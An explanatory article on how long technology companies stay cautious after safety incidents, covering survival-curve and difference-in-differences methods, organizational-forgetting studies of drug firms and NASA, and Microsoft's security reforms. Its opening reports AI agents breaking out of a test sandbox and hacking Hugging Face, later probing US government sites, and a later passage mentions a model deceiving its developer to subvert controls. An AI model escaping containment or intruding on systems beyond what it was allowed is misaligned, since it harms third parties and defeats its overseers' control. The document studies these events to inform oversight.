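# How long caution lasts after a serious safety incident at a technology company

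## What counts as caution and how its duration is measured

After a serious safety incident, such as a data breach or a dangerous product failure, a technology company often changes how it works. It may halt a product, spend more on security, set up a new team or accept duties that a regulator imposes. Observers call all of this caution, though a two-week pause and a ten-year control protect people very differently. The longer these changes last, the more time regulators and the public have to secure firmer protections. If most of the changes are gone within a year, regulators and the public have only that year to do so.

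AI companies now provide cases too. In July 2026, models made by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. In one form, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The models in the July incident were working as AI agents, systems that pursue a task through many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers train and test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep their actions from reaching anything outside.

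### Six kinds of reform

A reform is any change a company makes after an incident to reduce the chance of another. Its reversal date is the day the company withdraws it, cuts it back to the earlier level or stops applying it. How these criteria apply depends on the kind of reform.

| Kind of reform | Typical form | What counts as reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Halting work | A pause in training, a delay to a release | Work resumes at its earlier pace, or the product comes out |
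| Spending | A larger security or safety budget | The extra money disappears, compared with what similar companies spend |
| Staff | A new safety team, a security chief who reports to the board | The company dissolves the team, shrinks it to its old size or strips the post of its authority |
| Written rules | A ban on certain content or uses, a published safety policy | The company deletes or loosens the rule, or stops enforcing it |
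| Technical controls | Isolation of test systems, automatic monitoring | Engineers switch the control off or exempt the work it used to cover |
| Legal duties | A new statute, or a consent order (a settlement with a regulator that binds a company to stated duties for a fixed period) | The term expires, lawmakers repeal the duty or the regulator stops enforcing it |

Some forms of caution are easier to date than others. A halt usually ends on a known day, but companies intend halts to end, so lifting one is no sign of bad faith. The measures a company has put in place by the time work restarts are better evidence of its caution. Written rules are harder to date because they can stay on a website for years after everyone has stopped applying them. How long technical controls last probably depends a good deal on their running cost. Separating two networks costs most in the weeks when engineers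 do the work, whereas monitoring costs money every day, which gives managers a constant reason to trim it.

One incident can produce several kinds of reform at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement from August, lists a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, a longer hold on the largest planned training run, stricter isolation for code that models write, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. These reforms give at least four answers to how long OpenAI stayed cautious after July, the shortest being the two-week pause.

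### Half-life

For reforms that come in amounts, such as money or staff, a convenient measure is the half-life, a term from physics for the time by which half of an effect has gone. Suppose an incident raises a company's security spending by an amount E₀ above where it would otherwise have been, and the extra then shrinks at a constant proportional rate λ (lambda) per year. After t years the remainder is

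E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

At the half-life h, the remainder is half of E₀, so e^(−λh) = 1/2. Taking logarithms gives

h = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

With λ = 0.35 per year, the half-life is about two years. An extra $8 million would shrink to $4 million after two years, $2 million after four and $1 million after six.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a computer simulation of AI providers and the incidents they cause. The simulation includes this kind of decay, with the weight of a past incident halving in about two rounds. Because that rate is a setting of the model, it is not evidence of how fast real companies forget.

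The constant rate is a strong assumption, since it implies that a reform is as likely to be reversed in its sixth year as in its first. A consent order, by contrast, binds at full strength until it expires. A budget may drop fast at first and then settle above its pre-incident level, in which case a half-life fitted to the early drop would miss the lasting increase.

### Survival curves and censored cases

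Many reforms, such as new rules, are either in force or not. For a group of such reforms, researchers can draw a survival curve, which plots the share still in force after each length of time. The half-life of the group is the time it takes for that share to fall to one half.

The method comes from medicine, where some patients are always still alive when a study closes. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier worked out in 1958 how to use these unfinished records, which statisticians call censored. A reform still in force when the data end is a censored case, because researchers know only its minimum duration. The Kaplan–Meier formula, which D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, derive step by step, is

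S(t) = ∏ (1 − d/n)

The product has one factor for each time up to t at which at least one reform ended. For each of these times, d is the number of reforms that ended then, and n is the number that were in force and under observation just before.

In an invented example of five reforms, a halt ends after 1 month, a budget increase after 12, a written rule after 24 and a legal duty after 60. The fifth, a technical control, is still in place when the data period ends, 18 months after it began.

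| Month | What happens | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The halt ends | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 12 | The budget returns to its old level | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 18 | Observation of the control stops | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 24 | The company withdraws the rule | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 60 | The legal duty expires | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The curve first drops below one half at month 24, so the group's half-life is 24 months. The censored control, which never ended, counts as a survivor for its 18 months and then leaves the calculation without lowering the curve. Excluding it would give a half-life of 12 months, and treating month 18 as its end would give 18 months. Both mistakes would understate how long caution lasted.

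The curve is very rough because it is based on only five cases. The 30% estimate at month 24 has a standard error of about 24 percentage points by Greenwood's formula, the usual measure of uncertainty for this kind of curve.

Company reforms also fit the method's assumptions poorly. The assumptions D'Arrigo and colleagues list include that censoring is unrelated to the outcome and that cases entering early have the same prospects as those entering late. Yet the censored reforms are mostly the newest ones, and a rule that an AI developer adopted in 2026 may face different pressures from one that a social network adopted in 2016. The standard curve also counts only the first event in each case, so it handles repeated halts badly. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI stopped training again in September 2026 and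 expects to "hit pause" in future too. Each such halt has to be a separate case in the data.

### Difference-in-differences

A survival curve shows how long a change lasted, but not whether the incident caused it. Security spending may rise at all firms because threats are growing, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase to the breach. Difference-in-differences removes the general rise by comparing the change in affected firms with the change in similar unaffected firms over the same period.

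Four invented numbers show how it works. Breached companies spent an average of $8 million on security in the year before their breaches and $12 million in the year after. Similar companies without a breach went from $7 million to $8 million. In millions of dollars, the estimated effect of a breach is

(12 − 8) − (8 − 7) = 3

If the breached companies spend $13 million two years later and the others spend $10.5 million, the estimate becomes (13 − 8) − (10.5 − 7) = 1.5. Half of the effect has gone because the other companies have been catching up, although the breached companies never cut their spending. By this measure the half-life is two years. Someone who looked only at the breached companies' budgets would have concluded that the reform was permanent and growing.

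The subtraction works only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the breach. Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call this assumption fundamentally untestable because nobody can observe what the affected group would have done otherwise. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the breach, which helps but cannot show that they would have continued to do so.

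Even that check sometimes fails. Wang and colleagues compare US counties in states that raised their minimum wage in 2007 with counties in states that did not. The comparison suggests that the increases reduced teen employment by 2.77%. But it also shows a 3.9% fall for 2006, before any of the increases, so employment trends in the two groups already differed. A comparison of breached companies with others could mislead in the same way if, for example, the breached companies were growing fast and their security budgets were already rising before the breach.

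If rivals in the comparison group read about a breach and tighten their own security, the estimate of the breach's effect will be too low, because the comparison group has also become more cautious.

### Missing cases and silent lapses

Well-known cases are not a random sample. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, and its totals depend heavily on how the events came to light. Of 110 attacks or attempts observed in the wild, 92 caused real harm, compared with 2 of 199 weaknesses that surfaced through responsible disclosure. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but that share rose to 40% when the researchers left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records. They decline to estimate failure rates from the collection.

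A list of corporate reforms has the same weakness, and the bias can run in either direction. Journalists are more likely to cover the repeal of a rule than its tenth uneventful year, which makes caution seem shorter-lived than it is. But companies also announce reforms and have little reason to announce their end, so some caution appears to last after it has stopped. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

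Duration is even harder to measure for AI because there are few cases. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 may have been the first public example of a leading AI developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most of the evidence on duration therefore has to come from other parts of the technology industry.

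When a reform lapses quietly, its end is also hard to date. An outsider may see a company apply a rule in January 2024 and find the company ignoring it in January 2025. The outsider knows only that the change happened between those dates, which statisticians call interval censoring. An analyst who uses the date of discovery may overstate how long the rule lasted by up to a year.

The law has begun to close part of this gap. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most powerful AI models, applies its strictest duties to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that these developers must publish and justify any material change to their safety framework within 30 days. This duty covers only the written framework, so cuts to the safety budget or a failure to replace departing safety staff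 can still go unnoticed.

### What makes an incident moderate

A moderate incident is one that harms or intrudes on outsiders and draws official attention, but kills no one and causes limited damage. The intrusion into Hugging Face is an example.

The definition fits on a scale for AI events published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, including a near miss. An "AI incident" involves actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It becomes a "serious AI incident" if someone dies or the harm is itself serious. A moderate incident therefore falls between a hazard and a serious incident. The definition also requires official attention, because an event that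 no authority notices puts little pressure on a company.

Other scales define severity levels differently. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents from L0 to L6 and reserves L4 for effects that reach another party, regardless of how much damage they do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses five levels based on the amount of damage. The second level, "minor", covers injuries without loss of life, or losses between $10,000 and $1 million. Some incidents that are moderate by the definition above would be minor on that scale.

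Most legal thresholds are far higher. California's SB 53 focuses on single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that such thresholds miss events of "moderate but real severity", such as a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. They find only one trigger in the law that doesn't require confirmed harm, which applies when a model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls. A company whose agents break into another firm's systems may therefore not have to report the incident to California, in which case the law would do little to determine how long the company's caution lasts.

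### Three views of how long caution lasts

Some observers think caution fades as attention moves on, so the survival curve falls steadily from the first weeks. Others think incidents leave lasting change because the teams, rules and controls that companies build in response remain after the alarm has passed, so the curve levels off well above zero. Still others doubt both views and argue that caution lasts only while outsiders enforce it. They expect the curve to stay high until the order or the scrutiny ends, then drop sharply.

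## The view that caution fades as attention moves on

Caution can fade even at a company that meant everything it announced after an accident, because its managers can concentrate on only so many things and safety competes with the rest of their work. While the accident is recent, they tend to give safety priority. As time passes, new products, costs and competitors take priority more often, without anyone deciding to be careless.

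Researchers call this drift organizational forgetting. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing organizational forgetting in a crisis context*, defines it as the unintended loss of knowledge or practices that an organization had acquired. Broekema argues that learning is cyclical, whereas many people assume that each crisis adds to earlier lessons and performance only improves. An organization learns quickly during a crisis and for some time afterwards, then more slowly, until it is losing lessons faster than it gains them. The losses continue until the next crisis, when how well the organization copes depends on how much it retained and how long the gap was.

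*Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that forgetting can also be deliberate. A manager who cancels an expensive monitoring programme after a quiet year hasn't forgotten anything in Broekema's sense. But the people the programme protected lose that protection either way, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the lapse was deliberate.

### Drug companies after a serious error

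The main statistical evidence comes from Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. They developed their theory from NASA's records of the Challenger (1986) and Columbia (2003) space shuttle disasters, then tested it on all the pharmaceutical firms that introduced drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1997 and 2004. Of these 146 firms, 48 had a serious drug error in that period, according to *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016), an account from the university where two of the researchers worked.

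The researchers counted three kinds of public events as serious errors: a firm withdrew a drug from the market on safety grounds, the FDA refused to approve a new drug, or a drug's label gained a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind. Attention is harder to observe, so they inferred it from what firms produced. They used patent applications to measure a focus on innovation, and drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials to measure a focus on safety.

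After a serious error, firms applied for significantly fewer patents, tested more and published more articles on trials. But Haunschild and colleagues write that "over time, this caution and investigation into potential problems declines". *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?*, in the trade magazine Safety+Health, reports that the fall in patenting also wore off. UT Austin News doesn't say how large the shift was or how quickly it faded. The study covered eight years, so some weakening must have been visible within roughly that time, but the half-life could be one year or five.

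The most original part of the theory is that one event starts both halves of the cycle. A serious error makes a firm focus on safety at the expense of innovation. Drug companies depend on new patents because old ones expire, so each year of reduced patenting leaves them with fewer future products, and investors notice. Meanwhile, the memory of the error fades. The more a firm shifts toward safety, the more its managers later want to catch up on innovation.

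Earlier research suggested that a company could be equally good at two competing goals. Polidoro told UT Austin News that "no single data point in our entire sample" supported this, and that firms oscillate between the goals instead. If that holds for technology companies, the reforms that take the most away from product work, most clearly a full pause in development, should come under pressure first.

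### Why attention moves on

Long periods without serious errors explain much of why caution fades. Such errors are rare even at firms that take few precautions, so a firm that relaxes will usually see nothing go wrong for some time. In the drug industry, if 48 of 146 firms had an error over eight years, the average firm's risk was about 5% a year, assuming a constant risk and a full eight years of data for every firm. A firm with that risk has a 77% chance of going five years without a serious error. If it relaxes so far that its risk doubles to 10%, the chance is still 59%. Managers who have doubled the risk will therefore, more often than not, see no serious errors for five years, and they may sincerely conclude that the old precautions were excessive.

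Polidoro told the student newspaper The Daily Texan that trying to correct a problem can itself create a false sense of security (*Researchers study shuttle explosions to explain why organizations repeat mistakes*, 2016). Once engineers have fixed the part that failed, people may feel they have dealt with the danger in general, although the next accident may start with a different part.

A firm's accounts also give managers a reason to relax precautions. Managers see the cost of safety every quarter in salaries, delayed launches and equipment, but the accounts don't record the accidents that were prevented. Precautions that cut a firm's annual risk of a serious error from 10% to 5% prevent one such error every twenty years on average, but the firm pays for them every year. The precautions may well be worth the money, but managers can't identify the year in which an error was prevented.

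Staff turnover then removes the people who would object. Broekema argues that the lessons of a crisis are held largely in the memories of those who went through it, because much of what they know is hard to write down. When experienced staff leave, especially when many leave at once, their successors inherit the procedures without the reasons for them. A change of leadership can do more damage. Broekema distinguishes losing a technique, such as a periodic quality check, from losing the assumptions and goals behind it, which can happen when a new executive board arrives. New leaders who did not go through the accident see that an approval process is slow but do not know why it exists.

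An organization can forget lessons even if everyone stays. Polidoro told The Daily Texan that communication channels change after a reorganization, so a warning that used to reach the right person no longer does, although the sender and recipient both still work there. Broekema adds that complex lessons often belong to teams rather than individuals, so breaking up a team can erase them immediately.

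Broekema expects the risk of forgetting to be highest when an external body, such as an official inquiry, draws the lessons, because they must first reach the organization and then the people within it who should apply them. Inquiries can also take so long that public attention and the political consensus for change may have faded by the time they report.

### A simulation of the cycle

Liu and Triantis (2024), in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, turned this theory into equations. Their method, system dynamics, treats a quantity as a stock that fills and drains over time, like water in a bath. The model has two stocks, the attention that a firm has available after an error (A) and its safety knowledge (K). In slightly simplified notation, they change as follows:

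dA/dt = E · (A* − A)/g − A/a

dK/dt = (S − K)/b while S is above K, and −(K − S)/d while S is below K

E is 1 when a serious error occurs and 0 otherwise, and A* is the level of attention the firm aims for after an error. S is the firm's focus on safety, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with A. The other four letters are times in months: g for attention to build up, a for it to wear off, b for the firm to learn and d for its knowledge to decay.

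In a further equation, the probability of an error falls as knowledge rises. An error raises attention, which builds knowledge and so makes further errors less likely. As errors become rarer, attention and then knowledge decline, and the risk rises again.

Between errors, the first equation reduces to dA/dt = −A/a, which is exponential decay with a half-life of about 0.693 · a. Liu and Triantis therefore assume that attention fades, so their simulation cannot be evidence that it does. They say that the model contains no new data and that nobody has yet checked it against real firms. The model is useful for working out what follows if the theory is right.

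The simplest runs cover 100 months, with one error in month 20. Attention rises immediately and then falls. Knowledge rises slowly, peaks later and then also declines. Liu and Triantis tried three levels of severity, and the mildest, which they call moderate, produced the least attention and the least knowledge. In another version, attention responds to the probability of an error instead of to a single shock. The firm then alternates between learning and forgetting in smaller and smaller cycles. Attention eventually returns to its starting level, but knowledge settles slightly above its own, so a small part of the gain can be permanent even in a model built to reproduce forgetting.

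Liu and Triantis also conclude that a delay in responding strongly affects how well a firm learns in later cycles. Their published runs vary the severity of the error, the volatility of the environment and the firm's tolerance for risk, but not the delay, so this conclusion rests on the structure of the equations. A stripped-down calculation shows why it is plausible, at least within a single cycle. Suppose that a firm's focus on safety jumps to its maximum of 1 after an error and then wears off with a = 12 months, a half-life of about eight months. If the firm starts with no relevant knowledge, its knowledge grows as

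K(t) = a/(a − b) · (e^(−t/a) − e^(−t/b))

until it meets the falling level of focus. With a learning time b of 6 months, knowledge peaks at 0.50 after about eight months. With a learning time of 24 months, it peaks at only 0.25, after about 17 months. Both firms had the same error and the same initial alarm, but in the slower one most of the attention had gone before the lessons were in place.

If caution fades as attention moves on, that is a reason to make changes early, while people still care. But acting early risks overreaction, and Broekema warns that organizations that overreact may adopt rules that create new problems without solving the original one.

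### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

The loss of two space shuttles is the best-known case of forgetting, and it inspired the theory. Challenger exploded soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. A presidential commission led by William Rogers investigated. Seventeen years later, insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. The damage let superheated air into the wing during re-entry, and all seven crew members died.

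The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its *Report Volume I* in 2003, began by asking why NASA had kept flying with known foam debris problems, and why managers had decided that the foam strike on Columbia was no threat despite their engineers' concerns. Both decisions fit the view that caution fades during quiet periods. Shuttles had lost foam before and returned safely, and each safe return made the next loss of foam look more acceptable.

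The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overconfident managers and engineers at NASA, and a safety culture struggling to hold together "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program". Investigators had expected a vigorous safety organization, very different from the one the Rogers commission had described. NASA had largely forgotten or ignored the lessons of Challenger, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com article on the report's release.

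The rules remained, but the board complained that people deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations" instead of the fundamentals of safety. A researcher counting written procedures in 2002 would have recorded the reforms as still in force.

NASA's record is weaker evidence on timing. The board described conditions at NASA in 2003, so the reforms could have decayed at almost any point in the previous 17 years. It is also unclear how much NASA had learned. The board thought organizational culture was strong enough to survive reorganizations and the transfer of key staff. If so, the old culture may have outlasted the reforms, and NASA would have learned less than the usual account suggests. Broekema allows for this possibility, noting that some organizations make changes only to give the impression of learning.

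Selection bias is also a problem. NASA attracted this scrutiny because it had a second disaster. An organization whose reforms held would have had no second disaster for a board to investigate, so the literature on forgetting would probably not include it.

### How far the argument carries

Drug companies are among the most heavily regulated firms in the world, which could strengthen the case that caution fades. If attention to safety fades at firms that need a regulator's approval for every new drug, it might fade faster at AI companies, which can release most products without such approval.

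However, regulation makes the drug results harder to interpret. Two of the three kinds of serious error, refused approvals and boxed warnings, are largely FDA decisions, and the firm may have needed to do some of the extra testing that followed to satisfy the agency. Such trials end once the firm has the results it needs, and the number of new trials and articles then falls. That decline would look like forgetting in the data, but it might only mean that the firm had finished the work.

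Haunschild and colleagues argue that the activities that return as caution fades lead to later errors, but they measure the fading through tests, articles and patents, which can change for other reasons. A firm that runs fewer trials five years after an error may be less careful, or it may have built what it learned into the way it designs drugs and need less effort to be equally safe. A firm that has just withdrawn a profitable drug also has less money for research, so its patent applications might fall and then recover with its finances.

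Caution can also weaken without disappearing. If a firm doubles its safety work after an error and then gives up half of the increase, it still does 50% more than before. The finding that caution declines over time is equally consistent with this outcome and with a complete return to the old level.

In *Driven to Distraction*, Park, Lehman and Ramanujam (2023) describe the evidence on whether organizations learn from failure at all as inconclusive and even conflicting. They argue that failures caused by human error take up so much of an organization's limited attention that little remains for anything else. This agrees with the theory's premise about attention, but it suggests that a strong reaction to one accident could leave a company less alert to other dangers. At least one study has found that organizations forget lessons from failures more slowly than lessons from successes.

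The cycle is not inevitable either. On Broekema's account, organizations forget during the long gaps between crises, so one that gets frequent reminders and retains lessons well could come close to cumulative learning. Smaller incidents might serve as reminders too. Cooke (2003) argues in *Learning from Incidents* that a system which encourages staff to report more incidents can sustain continuous improvement and reduce the risk of disaster. By this reasoning, an AI company that logged and discussed every minor escape from a sandbox would give its staff a reason to stay careful long after the publicity had ended.

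The argument is strongest for reforms that need continuing attention. A review process works only if reviewers take it seriously, and monitoring is useful only if people act on the alerts. Fading attention matters less for a test network that engineers have already cut off from the internet, because the network can stay cut off even after people forget the reason.

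## The view that incidents leave lasting change

The case for lasting change rests mainly on reforms that keep working without anyone's attention, such as disconnecting a test network. Supporters of this view can accept that alarm fades within a year or two, if by then the company has changed its tools, rules and jobs in ways that later managers have little reason to undo. Some also think organizations remember failures longer than the theory of learning and forgetting implies.

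### How long launch organizations remember a failure

The best-known evidence on organisational memory comes from rocket launches. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the companies and government programmes that launch satellites and spacecraft into orbit. The industry suits the question because failures are fairly common and obvious when they happen. The data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the study in strategy+business.

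Madsen and Desai used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of a failed launch depended on an organization's earlier successes and failures. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, whereas past successes brought little improvement. The model also included a depreciation parameter so that older experience could count for less than recent experience. They estimated that after one year, organizations kept 89% of the knowledge from a failure but only 34% of the knowledge from a success.

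If organizations forget at a constant rate, these figures imply that knowledge gained from failures has a half-life of about six years, compared with about eight months for knowledge gained from successes. After five years, an organization would still have 56% of what it learned from a failure, but less than 1% of what it learned from a success.

Madsen and Desai attribute the difference to what people do after a failure, when they want to fix the error, record its causes and decide who was responsible. People then use the written record to guide later choices. The researchers cite NASA's handling of falling foam. When the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulation in 2002 and came home safely, NASA barely investigated. After the loss of Columbia, investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai warns in University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher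 finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) that managers may fire people or replace the whole workforce instead of learning from what happened.

Even with a half-life of six years, an organization would have kept only about 14% of its lessons over the 17 years between the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

The estimate may also be partly a statistical artefact. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study among several that use running totals of past successes and failures to explain each outcome. The researchers tested this method on random outcomes with a constant 1% chance of failure, so there was nothing to learn. The method still found significant learning from failure in far more than the 5% of cases expected by chance.

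One reason is that, when outcomes are grouped by the number of earlier failures, every group except the last is a run of successes that ends in one failure. In each of these groups, the failure comes after the largest number of successes, so the regression associates past successes with a higher risk of failure. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so the regression can fit both patterns only by treating past failures as making the next outcome safer.

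The researchers then studied US liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. Using the usual method, they again found strong evidence of learning, but the effect was only about half as large as the one the method had produced in random data. When they used a method based only on recent outcomes, they found no learning. If anything, after a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was more likely to die within a day too, with a risk of about 1.9% instead of 1.2%.

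None of this refutes the launch study. According to the critique, other researchers' adjustments may have reduced the problem, and the discounting of older launches could be one of these. A death in surgery also seldom leads to an inquiry like the one after the loss of Columbia. Still, the 89% figure is too uncertain to support the case for permanence on its own. It also comes from an industry in which a failure usually destroys the organization's own rocket. A technology company whose failure mostly hurts other people may have less reason to remember it.

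### Why some reforms are hard to undo

Lessons from an incident last longer when employees don't have to remember them. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a procedure for writing secure software that the company made mandatory in the mid-2000s, includes automatic tools that scan code for known kinds of flaw (Lipner and Howard, 2005, *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*). When an attack has led the company to add a check, the tools still warn programmers who join years later.

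Default settings work in a similar way. Under the Lifecycle, features that few customers need should be off by default. Once customers have built their systems around a locked-down default, loosening it takes a deliberate decision, and whoever makes it will have to explain why if attackers get in.

A required procedure changes the default. Before the reform, a busy product team could ship its software on time without thinking about security. Under the Lifecycle, the team first has to go through a Final Security Review by an independent central team, and a manager who wants to skip the review has to seek an exception. Inertia therefore helps to keep this reform in place, although it weakens reforms that depend on continued effort.

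Scanners and redesigned approval systems have the same advantage as separated networks, because most of their cost comes at the start, while people are still alarmed and money is available. Removing them later would take work.

Reforms can also last by becoming part of people's jobs. The Lifecycle created jobs for advisers and trainers and required engineers to take security training every year. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reported that Microsoft later tied security to every employee's performance review. Jobs and appraisals probably preserve reforms less well than tools do, though. After Challenger, NASA increased the number and status of its safety staff, according to UT News' *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016), but its learning still waned under deadline pressure.

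### Microsoft's first reforms

Microsoft offers an unusually long test of this view, because it made large public reforms in 2002 and official investigators examined its security again two decades later.

In 2001, several worms, programs that spread between computers without human help, exploited flaws in Microsoft's products. Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, responded in January 2002 with a memo to all employees announcing an initiative called Trustworthy Computing. He wanted software to be as dependable as electricity or the telephone, according to a passage quoted in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). Developers were to put security before new features, which had long been their main concern. Customers interviewed for eWeek's *Gates* doubted that the company would follow through.

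The next month the Windows division stopped writing new code for its forthcoming server system. Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported a one-month suspension for security training and a review of existing code. It lasted nearly two months, according to an email from Gates to customers that Fisher (2002) covered that July in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*. The halt took 8,500 engineers off their normal work and accounted for most of the $100 million or more that Microsoft spent on the effort in six months. Staff filled a 950-seat hall twice a day for five days of training, according to Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security*. The halt ran almost twice as long as planned, which is some evidence that companies don't always cut safety work short, although the first estimate may simply have been poor.

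After development resumed, Microsoft made much of what engineers had done during the halt routine. Lipner and Howard, who both worked there, write that the campaigns of early 2002 compressed work that should have been spread across a product's whole life into a few weeks. Teams did their reviews late in development only because Windows had already reached that stage when the order came, but Microsoft concluded that late reviews were good practice and kept them. It added the Final Security Review in late 2002 and early 2003, and then required the full procedure for nearly all software that handled personal data, served organizations or connected to the internet.

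Early results were good. In its first two years, the web server in Windows Server 2003 needed one security bulletin, for a component that was off by default. Lipner and Howard said it was too early to make firm claims from such figures. Their caution was fair, since they were judging their own employer's work after a short trial.

In September 2014, during a round of layoffs, Microsoft dissolved the Trustworthy Computing group as a separate unit and moved the remaining staff into its cloud business and its legal department. The Security Development Lifecycle continued, but Microsoft no longer had a separate Trustworthy Computing group to argue for security across the company.

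### The 2023 intrusion and a second round of reform

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud email service and reached the inboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). Senior US officials were among the victims. The hackers had forged login credentials with a signing key from 2016. When the official review ended, Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained the key, GeekWire reported.

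The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, conducted that review. It judged the intrusion preventable and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" in its executive summary, excerpted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* reported that the board quoted Gates's memo at length and concluded that Microsoft "has drifted away from this ethos".

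The old key shows why it matters whether a safeguard is automatic. The board found that Microsoft staff had replaced signing keys of this type by hand, and that the company stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process led to a major outage. The 2016 key therefore still worked in 2023. An automatic system would have needed much less continuing attention from managers.

Microsoft had begun its second round of reform, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, a few months before the board reported. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The same memo tied part of senior leaders' pay to security milestones, according to Unmitigated Risk. By April 2025 the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). By that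 count, the effort was about 22 times as large as the Windows halt. Yet *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes the company's claim of a record effort because, unlike in 2002, Microsoft did not stop developing its main products.

Microsoft's latest progress report, *Securing our future* (July 2026), describes reforms that should last. Phishing-resistant login checks, which a stolen password alone cannot defeat, cover 99.97% of user-device pairs. Default settings stop 83% of the company's software production lines from using code from unapproved sources. Microsoft also removed 1.4 million unused applications, which nobody is likely to reinstall.

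The initiative is far from finished. It had 28 objectives in November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three at their target, three nearly there and twelve with significant progress, which leaves ten unaccounted for if the total has not changed. Microsoft has also concluded that such foundations are "durable only when they're continuously validated", which suggests that reforms need upkeep to last.

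Sources disagree about whether security is still Microsoft's first priority. In February 2026 Nadella replaced the security chief, Charlie Bell, with Hayete Gallot, who came from a customer-facing post at Google Cloud. Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, took this as a sign that Microsoft now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure. Nadella's announcement, *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026), gives this argument some support, since the progress he mentions is mostly commercial. But he also calls security a core priority, and one memo is weak evidence of how engineers spend their time. Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, reports that by September company leaders were saying the culture change had begun to produce results, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

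### What lasted and what lapsed

Microsoft's reforms had very different lifetimes.

| Reform | Began | What became of it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to Windows development | February 2002 | Work resumed | Nearly 2 months |
| Trustworthy Computing as a separate group | 2002 | Microsoft dissolved it in 2014 | About 12 years |
| Security as the first priority | January 2002 | Lapsed by 2023, on the board's account | At most 21 years |
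| Security Development Lifecycle | 2004 | Still in force, by the company's account | At least 20 years |
| Secure Future Initiative | November 2023 | Still in force in July 2026 | At least 2 years and 8 months |

Microsoft kept using its Security Development Lifecycle after the priority on security that led to it had faded. Twenty years after adopting the procedure, Microsoft still described it as "fundamental" to how the company develops products.

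When Microsoft stopped putting security first is much harder to date, and the 21 years in the table are only an upper limit. When Gates stepped back in 2008, David Rice, who wrote a book on insecure software, told Computerworld that security had risen from a "tertiary" issue in 2002 to an "ancillary" one. If Rice was right, security never became the first priority in practice, and the board was measuring Microsoft in 2023 against an ideal the company had stated in 2002 but not reached.

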